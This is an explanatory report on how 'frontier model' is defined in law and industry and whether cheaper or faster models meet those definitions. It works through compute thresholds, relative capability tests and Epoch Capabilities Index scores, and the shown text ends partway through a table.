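# Can cheaper and faster AI models be called frontier models? How the term is defined and used

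## What the question is and the terms it needs

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models at a given time, able to write, program, reason and do many other kinds of work. The term has no agreed definition. Some people use it for the models that score highest, others for the models that could do the most damage, and legislators mostly use it for models that took an enormous amount of computation to train. Developers have lately also used it more loosely, for models whose main attraction is that they are cheaper or faster.

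On September 22, 2026, OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, at half the price of their predecessors, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it says costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. xAI had released Grok 4.7 the day before with a similar pitch. In the Axios article *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, Mills (2026) described an industry shifting from competing to build the best model to competing on cost.

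The main definitions of "frontier model" in law and industry don't include the price customers pay. The closest thing to a price test was in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the bill's final version covered a new model only if training it cost more than $100 million. That threshold measures the developer's spending, and a model that is expensive to train can still be cheap to use.

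### Where the term came from

The phrase moved into AI policy in July 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper published on July 6 with 24 listed contributors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, applied it to highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. "General-purpose model" means nearly the same thing. The paper acknowledged that its definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. It suggested training computation as a first way to identify candidates, with very large amounts marking a model for attention, but warned that good data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance.

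Twenty days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), the founders used "frontier models" to mean models still in development that would exceed existing capabilities, which, taken literally, excludes everything already on sale. That summer, Futurum Group's analyst note *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* described the term as "not necessarily a widely-accepted term yet". The Forum now uses a wider definition, under which a frontier model is one that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

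Governments took up the idea within months, often under other names. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered "dual-use foundation models". The European Union's AI Act refers to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short) and does not use the word "frontier", as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model*. The British government used the word in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it published in May 2024, and California and New York have since written "frontier model" into their statutes.

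### Training, running and the arithmetic of both

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with a piece of text. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. During training, the developer has the model predict each next token in an immense quantity of text and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests. Developers pay for training up front and for inference with every request. They generally charge by the million tokens, at a lower rate for input than for output. Below, "$4/$20" means $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

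The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers. For training compute, the total that went into making a model, researchers use a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with scale, explains the factor of 6. Passing one token forward through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about 4, for a total of about 6.

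*Inverse Scaling* (2023), which credits the rule to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, used it for models with no available compute estimate. One of these was OPT, which Meta released in 2022. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters, and the training run covered 180 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (180 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP

A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a law treats a model differently. It is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union, about 53 times the compute used to train OPT, and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York, about 530 times OPT's compute.

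The rule is rough because the derivation in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) drops a term that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once, so the estimate is somewhat low for a model trained on long documents. It is still accurate enough to tell 10^23 from 10^25, which is mostly what the argument over frontier models requires.

Running a model follows a simpler rule. *LLMCarbon* (2023), a method for estimating the carbon footprint of language models, puts inference compute at about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token processed. The number of training tokens has dropped out, and this is why a model can be cheap to run and yet costly to train. Take two invented models:

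| | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute per token when running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, long training | 20 billion | 100 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^10 FLOP |
| Large, short training | 200 billion | 2 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^11 FLOP |

The small model takes five times as much compute to train as the large one and a tenth as much to run. Its training compute is above the European threshold, while the large model's is below it. If the two answered equally well, a developer that expected to process more than about 27 trillion tokens for its customers would use less compute overall by building the small one, because the savings from running it would exceed the extra compute for training. Developers of popular services therefore have good reason to build the small model.

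A customer's bill also depends on how many tokens the model uses for a job. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much they write. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* presents this setting as a choice between more intelligence and faster, cheaper results. The price per token can therefore mislead. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, Opus 5.5's list price is only 20% below Opus 5's, and the 40% saving Anthropic cites for typical workloads comes partly from the newer model using fewer tokens to finish a task.

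### Flagships, small siblings and how models get cheaper

Most large developers sell a family of models. The flagship is the most capable at a given time, and the smaller models cost less and respond faster. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced one such family in June, with Sol as the flagship, Terra for everyday work and Luna as the fast, affordable model. The names were meant to mark lasting "capability tiers", but they shifted to different tiers within three months. In the GPT-6 generation, the flagship is Astra and Sol is the mid-priced model below it, so a model's name does not reliably indicate its rank.

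Developers can make a model cheaper or faster in several ways, which they can combine. In distillation, they train a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), so the student gains much of the teacher's ability without repeating all of its training. Pruning deletes parameters that contribute little. Lower precision, or quantization, stores each parameter in fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16, which saves memory and time. A mixture-of-experts model holds many blocks of parameters but uses only a few of them for each token. For such models, *LLMCarbon* uses the size of the underlying dense model in both rules, rather than the full parameter count. Other savings leave the model unchanged. They come from faster chips, better serving software, a thinner profit margin, and caching, which keeps the processed form of a prompt so that the next request need not repeat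 the work.

Distillation, pruning and lower precision all produce a model from another model, called a derived model in the later discussion of the law, while a faster chip does not. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which of these led to a price cut. OpenAI credited its September reductions to better inference and caching, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (2026). Tech Brew's *Maybe you don't need the brand name AI* reports that the average price of a token has fallen about 90% since 2023 because of improvements in hardware and software, and that American labs accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models to skip expensive research and training.

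A low price also does not mean that a model is small. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is one of the largest models released for download. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) nevertheless introduced it as a possible rival to the best American systems "at a fraction of the cost". At $3/$15, it was about 40% cheaper than Anthropic's Opus models of that summer. By late September, it was 25% cheaper than Opus 5.5, which was priced at $4/$20.

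### Five test cases

"Cheaper or faster model" covers several things, and a definition of "frontier" may include one and exclude another. This report therefore tests each definition against the same five cases.

| Case | Description | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A new flagship that costs less than its predecessor | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| B | A small sibling | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| C | The same trained model, served faster or at lower precision | Fast mode for Claude Opus 5.5 |
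| D | A low-compute model from another developer that matches last year's best | Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B |
| E | A model with very large training compute that scores below the current best | GPT-4 |

Opus 5.5 is a good, though imperfect, example of case A. Anthropic's previous flagship for the general public, Claude Fable 5.1, cost two and a half times as much. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the cheaper model "the new leading model" but claims only that it matches Fable 5.1 on most work, whereas Franzen concluded that its benchmark results largely exceed Fable's. On its page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first among 212 models in its price class, with an index score of 58 against a median of 25. Opus 4.5 is an older and simpler example. Anthropic released that flagship in November 2025 at $5/$25, a third of the $15/$75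 it had charged for Opus 4, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*.

For case B, GPT-6 Sol costs $2/$10 and Luna $0.10/$0.50, so Luna's output costs one-fortieth as much as that of Opus 5.5. Both are less capable than Astra, but OpenAI described them as bringing frontier intelligence to faster, more affordable tiers and said it had trained them with methods similar to Astra's, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), a news summary of its announcement. Anthropic's equivalent is Sonnet 5.5, which the company's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) presents as a "faster, lower-cost complement" to Opus 5.5.

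Case C involves no new training. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation says that a customer who switches on fast mode gets output up to 2.5 times faster, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". An earlier version of the page said "Same model weights and behavior (not a different model)". (Weights are, for practical purposes, the parameters.) Anthropic charged double for fast mode on Opus 5. OpenAI likewise announced that it would run GPT-5.6 Sol on hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras at up to 750 tokens per second. Case C also includes running a model at lower precision. Serving a downloaded open model with 4-bit parameters means rounding every parameter, and the rounded copy may answer a little worse than the original.

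The example for case D is Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in February 2026. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026), an essay on a personal blog, reports that the model runs on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on select benchmarks. Its input tokens cost $0.10 per million, compared with $3.00 for Sonnet 4.5. Matching on select benchmarks does not establish that the two models are equally capable overall. Sonnet 4.5 was a leading model of 2025 but not clearly the best, since Anthropic released Opus 4.5 two months later.

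However, that Qwen model's training compute must be low, even if we don't know how many tokens Alibaba used. The model is a mixture of experts with, according to its name, about 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active on any one token. Under the 6 × N × D rule, with the active parameters as N, Alibaba would have needed more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

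GPT-4, the example for case E, is neither especially cheap nor especially fast. Rijo reports that the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and that the earliest was GPT-4, from March 2023. It was widely regarded as the best model in the world when it came out, but newer models have long since passed it. It is included to check the compute test, because a model's training compute stays the same however far its ranking falls.

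## Frontier as matching or beating the most capable models

In the most literal sense of "frontier model", a model qualifies by how well it performs compared with other models. The Frontier Model Forum, the British government and the European Union all define the idea this way, but they differ on which models to compare against and whether matching them is enough.

### The wordings

To decide which companies may join, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". This can be shown with "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments" (a benchmark is a standard set of scored tasks). The Forum calls the definition "intentionally more expansive" than the current state of the art, because it wants more companies to be able to contribute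 to its work.

The Frontier Model Forum's first definition excluded models already on sale, which conflicted with its membership rule. The founding announcement, published by Anthropic (2023) and its partners, applied the term only to "large-scale" models but opened membership to organizations that "develop and deploy" frontier models. The 12-month allowance removes this contradiction. The membership criteria in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) are also looser, requiring a firm to show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.

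The UK government's *AI Safety Summit*, an introduction published before the November 2023 event, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It added that work to identify the frontier was still under way. A companion discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, gave the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as examples and placed "sub-frontier foundation models" outside the summit's scope.

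The Seoul commitments of May 2024 dropped "today's" and added "systems", but otherwise kept the earlier wording. In the policy database AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promise to assess and manage severe risks, but only for frontier models and systems.

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act uses nearly the same words to define "high-impact capabilities", the main criterion for a systemic-risk model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the article as describing capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission expects this level to change as capabilities increase, and it assesses whether a model is among the most advanced when the developer notifies the Commission. In a separate Q&A, the Commission explains "most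 advanced" as "state-of-the-art", the standard that the Forum chose to go beyond.

Sources disagree on whether Article 3(64) settles a model's legal status. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, since a very capable model with near-perfect guardrails might pose no systemic risk. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that a capable model may in exceptional cases pose no such risk, but it rejects safeguards as grounds for an exemption.

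"The most advanced models" is also plural, and nobody has said how many models it covers. A model might have to equal the very best one or only the weakest member of a leading group, and these readings can give opposite results. The British government had used the models behind ChatGPT as an example of frontier AI. In its *AI Safety Summit Policy Recommendations* (2023), the Gradient Institute, a research organization, applied the British definition with an added clause about danger and concluded that the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in ChatGPT were not frontier AI because their capabilities were limited.

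### Six invented models

The tests are easier to compare in symbols. Suppose that one score sums up each model's ability. Let s be the score of the model in question, and let B(t) be the best score among all other models in wide use by date t. Then, reading "most advanced" strictly:

Seoul test: s ≥ B(t)

Forum test: s > B(t − 12 months)

The Forum's test is therefore close to the Seoul test with a year's delay. The Forum also requires a model to outperform the others, while a tie is enough to pass the Seoul test. The table applies both tests to six invented models on July 1 of two successive years.

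| Model | In wide use from | Score | Year 2: Forum | Year 2: Seoul | Year 3: Forum | Year 3: Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a flagship | January, year 1 | 50 | No | No | No | No |
| Birch, a flagship | May, year 1 | 60 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cedar, a flagship | March, year 2 | 75 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cedar Mini, its small sibling | March, year 2 | 66 | Yes | No | No | No |
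| Elm, a cheap rival | May, year 2 | 60 | No | No | No | No |
| Fir, a flagship | November, year 2 | 84 | Not yet released | Not yet released | Yes | Yes |

In July of year 2, the best model that has been in wide use for 12 months is Birch, which scores 60. Cedar Mini scores 66, so it passes the Forum's test but fails the Seoul test, because Cedar scores 75. A year later, Cedar Mini has the same parameters and score but fails both tests, because Cedar has now been in wide use for more than 12 months and the Forum's threshold has risen to 75.

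Cedar Mini would have lost its frontier status even if no other company had released anything. A smaller model released on the same day as a better flagship can pass the Forum's test for at most 12 months, after which it fails because it does not outperform the flagship. Cedar remains a frontier model until Fir, the first model to beat it, has been in wide use for a year.

Although Elm and Birch have the same score, Birch passes the Forum's test in year 2 and Elm does not, because Elm has to outperform Birch and Birch does not have to outperform itself. The looser reading of the Seoul wording could also change the table, since Cedar Mini would be in the leading group in year 2 if a regulator decided that the group began at 65.

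### Which benchmarks, and how many

Models have separate scores on different benchmarks. The Forum's phrase "a range of" suggests that leading on one benchmark is not enough, but it does not specify how many are needed or whether a model must lead on each of them or on average.

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) worked out how a regulator could apply Article 3(64). This external study was written for the Commission's research service and does not represent the Commission's position. In early 2025, they ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). They combined the results by principal component analysis, a statistical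 method that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. The weights were 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval, and they subtracted 5.25 from the total.

Each benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1. The line is the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses. For illustration, the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which its small sibling, GPT-4o mini, narrowly failed to match:

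| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.2% | 44.4% | 52.1% | 87.8% | 0.80 |

The small model is ahead on two benchmarks and behind on the other two. A regulator that used only GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 would have put it above the line. The overall ranking changed little when Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one benchmark. Its correlation with the original ranking was 0.91 to 0.93 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order. The choice of benchmarks therefore matters mainly for models close to the line.

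Small models ranked both above and below GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3-mini ranked first of all 33 models, and o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also above GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was well below it.

A model's results also depend on how the tester runs it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, finished third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer, a fault noted in the study. None of the definitions specifies an effort setting or a token allowance, so a model could meet a definition at high effort and fail to meet it at low effort. It makes sense to judge a model at its best, since the definitions are about what a model can do.

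Old benchmarks favor small models, because once the best models are near the maximum score, weaker ones can get similar scores despite being less capable. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark when the top three models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a stricter rule from the safety framework of Microsoft, a member of the Forum, which uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. Microsoft's rule would exclude a benchmark with a top score of 90%, which Hobbhahn and colleagues would keep.

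The Forum's definition uses "or", so a general-purpose model with unremarkable benchmark results could apparently qualify by outperforming older models on "high-risk capability assessments" alone, such as tests of how well it can help with cyberattacks.

### Leading in one field only

All the definitions exclude narrow systems, however good. The British discussion paper did not cover AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, or AlphaGo, which plays Go. The summit included narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, but as a separate category from frontier AI.

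A general-purpose model that leads only in programming is harder to classify. In the study for the Commission's research service, the first principal component, interpreted as general capability, explained 69% of the variation among models. A model that is good at one thing therefore tends to be good at others, but some models can still specialize. One that leads only in programming would probably fail the Forum's benchmark test, which calls for a range of benchmarks, and it matches the most advanced models in only one respect. It can accurately be called "frontier in programming", but calling it a "frontier model" without that qualification would overstate its capabilities.

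### Wide deployment and unreleased models

The Forum does not define "widely deployed". Suppose Cedar's developer had given it to 50 companies in March and to the public in September. If the 12 months began in September, Cedar Mini would stay at the frontier six months longer than if they began in March, because of a decision about Cedar's release. European law has a more precise concept, "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. This sets a clear date but does not require that many people use the model.

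Unreleased models cannot raise the Forum's threshold, because only widely deployed models count toward it. But an unreleased model can itself be a frontier model, since a model does not have to be deployed to qualify.

The Seoul wording has no such limit, so the most advanced models could include one that only its developer has seen. The signatories clearly had unreleased models in mind, because they also promised to assess risks before deployment and to secure unreleased model weights. Taken literally, the wording means that if a company had an internal model with a score of 95 in year 2, Cedar and every other model on sale would fail the Seoul test, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. It makes more sense to hold internal models to the commitments but leave them out of the comparison.

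The EU Act supports the same reading. It compares models against "recorded" capabilities, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A laboratory's experiments therefore probably don't count as part of the standard for comparison, though it is less clear whether an unreleased model counts when a company uses it for everyday work.

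A small model can rank first among public models because its developer has held back a larger one. When o3-mini came first in the 2025 ranking, OpenAI had not yet released the larger o3.

### A moving line or a fixed one

The main objection to relative definitions is that a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will be covered, because that depends on how capable the model turns out to be and on what competitors release in the meantime. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that developers generally cannot measure capabilities until after training, but can estimate training compute beforehand. It also warns that when a law's scope is uncertain, some companies comply more than they need to and others break the rules unintentionally. Under the European procedure, a developer that wants to show that its model is not among the most advanced may have to do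 so before training ends, using forecasts of the model's benchmark results.

One objection to fixed thresholds is that they go out of date. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and according to the same paper the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, describes a similar problem with the EU's compute threshold, which dates from 2023. In April 2026, tens of models were expected to exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

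The May 2024 version of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, combined a compute threshold with a capability test. The test covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024, including models that reached that level with less compute. Because the level was fixed to 2024, the test would have covered more and more ordinary models as the technology improved. Legislators later replaced it with a minimum training cost.

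Hobbhahn and colleagues instead recommend resetting the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, so that older models that fall below it no longer count as frontier models. Developers would then know the current threshold but not the one that will apply when a long project ends.

The objection matters most where a law imposes penalties. It matters much less for the Forum, which only has to decide whom to admit, and for a buyer who wants to know whether a model is among the best today.

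### The five cases

None of these definitions mentions price or speed, and only the Forum's first one mentioned size. Under the current wordings, whether a cheap model counts as frontier depends only on its capabilities. In early December 2026, the Forum's threshold is the best model that was in wide use by early December 2025. One candidate is Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

A cheaper new flagship (case A) can pass both tests. Claude Opus 5.5 should easily pass the Forum's test if, as Anthropic says, it matches Fable 5.1 on most work. The strict Seoul test also requires it to match the best models from other companies, including OpenAI's Astra.

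GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the smaller models in case B, fail the strict Seoul test because their flagship, Astra, is more capable. They pass the Forum's test if they outperform the best models of late 2025, which is more likely for Sol than for the much cheaper Luna. Like Cedar Mini, they can pass only until their flagship has been in wide use for a year.

Fast mode (case C) runs the same model with the same capabilities, so it has the same status as the standard version. A lower-precision copy needs its own test, though any difference in capability would affect its status only if the model is near the frontier threshold.

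Whether Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B (Case D) counts as a frontier model depends on the date. If it matches Claude Sonnet 4.5 across a range of benchmarks, and not only on select ones, it would have been a frontier model when Alibaba released it in February 2026, despite its low training compute. Sonnet 4.5 was then about five months old and did not yet count toward the Forum's line. Once Sonnet 4.5 passed the 12-month mark in September 2026, matching it was no longer enough.

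GPT-4 (case E) met both tests when it came out and now meets neither.

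## How close cheaper models come to the best ones

Under the relative definitions, a cheap model's status depends on how it compares with models released at other times, which were often tested on different benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for such comparisons. On the ECI, the better cheap models of 2026 trail the flagships by a few months. The gap is wider on some harder tests, though a cheaper model scores highest on at least one.

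### How the index works

A single benchmark is little help in comparing GPT-4 with the models of late 2026, because a test that was hard in 2023 is now too easy to separate the best models. The index gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

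expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. The page compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

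| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark results alone, without using release dates, training compute or human judgments of which tests are hard. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI.

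The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI explains that a score means nothing by itself, but differences between scores are meaningful, and a 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. For reference, Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

In November 2026, the index moved to Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model and the probability that one model is more capable than another. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The Frontier Model Forum's definition requires a model to "outperform" older ones but doesn't specify how certain this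 has to be.

The index may make open-weight models (models anyone can download) look closer to the best than they are. Developers can tune their models for well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. A single overall score also hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra initially scored 166 overall and a record 170 in mathematics, but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

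Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that the index also depends on how it treats perfect scores. Its formula never produces exactly 100%, so the index treats a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% implies a capability 11 points higher than a score of 99% does. The choice of cutoff therefore matters most for the strongest models, which have the most near-perfect scores.

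Scores also change as new results come in. Astra's had risen from 166 to 169 by November. A difference of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, especially when the scores are from different months.

### Flagships and their siblings

Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 when Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026. Before that, Opus 5.5 and Astra shared the top spot, ahead of Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which each scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Opus 5.5 costs $4/$20, and Astra cost $10/$50 at launch. So for several weeks, a cheaper new flagship (case A) roughly matched the best public model at 40% of the price per token.

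Small siblings (case B) usually trail by more. These scores come from the August 2026 edition of the table that Epoch AI publishes:

| Flagship | ECI | Smaller model | ECI | Gap in points, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153.4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | 150.7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142.9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | 149.0 | 7 |
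| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | GPT-5.4 nano | 146.5 | 10 |

At 14 points a year, these gaps equal two to eight months of progress. The smaller models also improve quickly. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of its family, scores slightly higher than GPT-5 mini did seven months earlier, and GPT-5.4 mini scores one point below the full GPT-5.

The original version of GPT-4 (case E) scores 126, about 20 points below GPT-5.4 nano, though it once led the index for roughly a year. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

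### The 12-month test with real scores

Claude Opus 4.5 could serve as the Forum's threshold in early December 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days before Opus 4.5, has a higher ECI. The table compares smaller and open-weight models from 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, again using the August scores.

| Model | Released | ECI | Uncertainty range | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (the line) | November 2025 | 153.4 | 150.9–160.4 | |
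| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 154.9 | 152.2–162.8 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 153.4 | 150.3–160.2 | No, by 0.02 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 | No |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 | 148.6–158.0 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 | 146.9–156.9 | No |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 149.0 | 145.8–155.0 | No |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | 146.5 | 143.6–152.3 | No |
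| Qwen 3.5 Flash (35B-A3B) | February 2026 | 144.1 | 140.9–149.4 | No |

Only Gemini 3.5 Flash is above the line, and only slightly. Sonnet 4.6 is in effect tied with Gemini 3 Pro, which isn't enough for a definition that requires a model to outperform the others. Most of these results are uncertain, since every range except Qwen's overlaps with Gemini 3 Pro's. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's table listed Gemini 3.5 Flash at 156.3 and Sonnet 4.6 at 152.6.

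The line will also move on December 11, when GPT-5.2 Pro will have been out for a year. Its score of 154.7 is only 0.2 below Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

Cheap models from the second half of 2026 do better. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $4/$20 by September, scored 162 in Lee's comparison, well above the line. GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the main examples of case B, are probably above it too, but the evidence is less direct. Either one would fall below the line only if it trailed Astra by more than 15 points, or more than 12 on Astra's original score, and the widest gap in the table of siblings is 10. Luna's gap could be unusually wide, though, because it is so much cheaper than Astra.

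The Qwen model, the example for case D, scores 144.1, about 3 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9), so it was not Sonnet's equal overall, though it matched Sonnet on select benchmarks. By these scores, it may still have been a frontier model for about five weeks. When Alibaba released it in late February 2026, the best model that had been out for 12 months was o1, at 142.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.6, reached the 12-month mark at the end of March and raised the threshold above Qwen's score.

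### How long a capability takes to become cheap

Estimates of the delay mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. Open-weight models are often cheap, though Kimi K3 is not. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models since January 2026 have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, so four months may be an underestimate. For instance, GLM-5.2 was still slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro seven months after Gemini 3 Pro came out.

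The delay also varies by skill. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model was about as good at cybersecurity as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier.

Forecasts are even more sensitive to the choice of test. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026), the founder of an AI company, plotted the delay on the main index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The delay was shrinking, and a straight line through the data reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin then did the same for 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average delay had stayed flat at just under five months.

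Smaller models from the same developers take about as long to catch up. Gemini 3.5 Flash overtook Gemini 3 Pro after six months, and Sonnet 4.6 matched Gemini 3 Pro after three. A reasonable estimate of the lag in general ability is therefore four to seven months, though some models catch up sooner.

The price of a fixed level of performance falls over the same period. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured this on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, the same performance costs one-sixth as much after about eight months. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, is that better training, including distillation, lets small models match older large ones.

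### Why 90% of a score is not 90% of the capability

*Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, September 2026) stated in its headline that mid-tier models deliver 90% of flagship capability at one-sixth of the cost. The cost figure is plausible because, by Roodman's estimate, it is the expected cost of matching a flagship from eight months earlier, but the 90% figure is harder to interpret.

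Capability has no natural zero, so a percentage of it has no fixed meaning. On the ECI scale, GPT-4's 126 is 72% of Fable 5.2's 174, but nobody would describe GPT-4 as having 72% of Fable's capability. Writers who give such percentages are usually dividing one benchmark score by another, and the same ratio can stand for very different gaps. The ECI formula shows how different. In each row below, the cheaper model gets 90% of the flagship's score:

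| Flagship's score | Cheaper model's score | Gap if the slope is 0.21 | Gap if the slope is 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |
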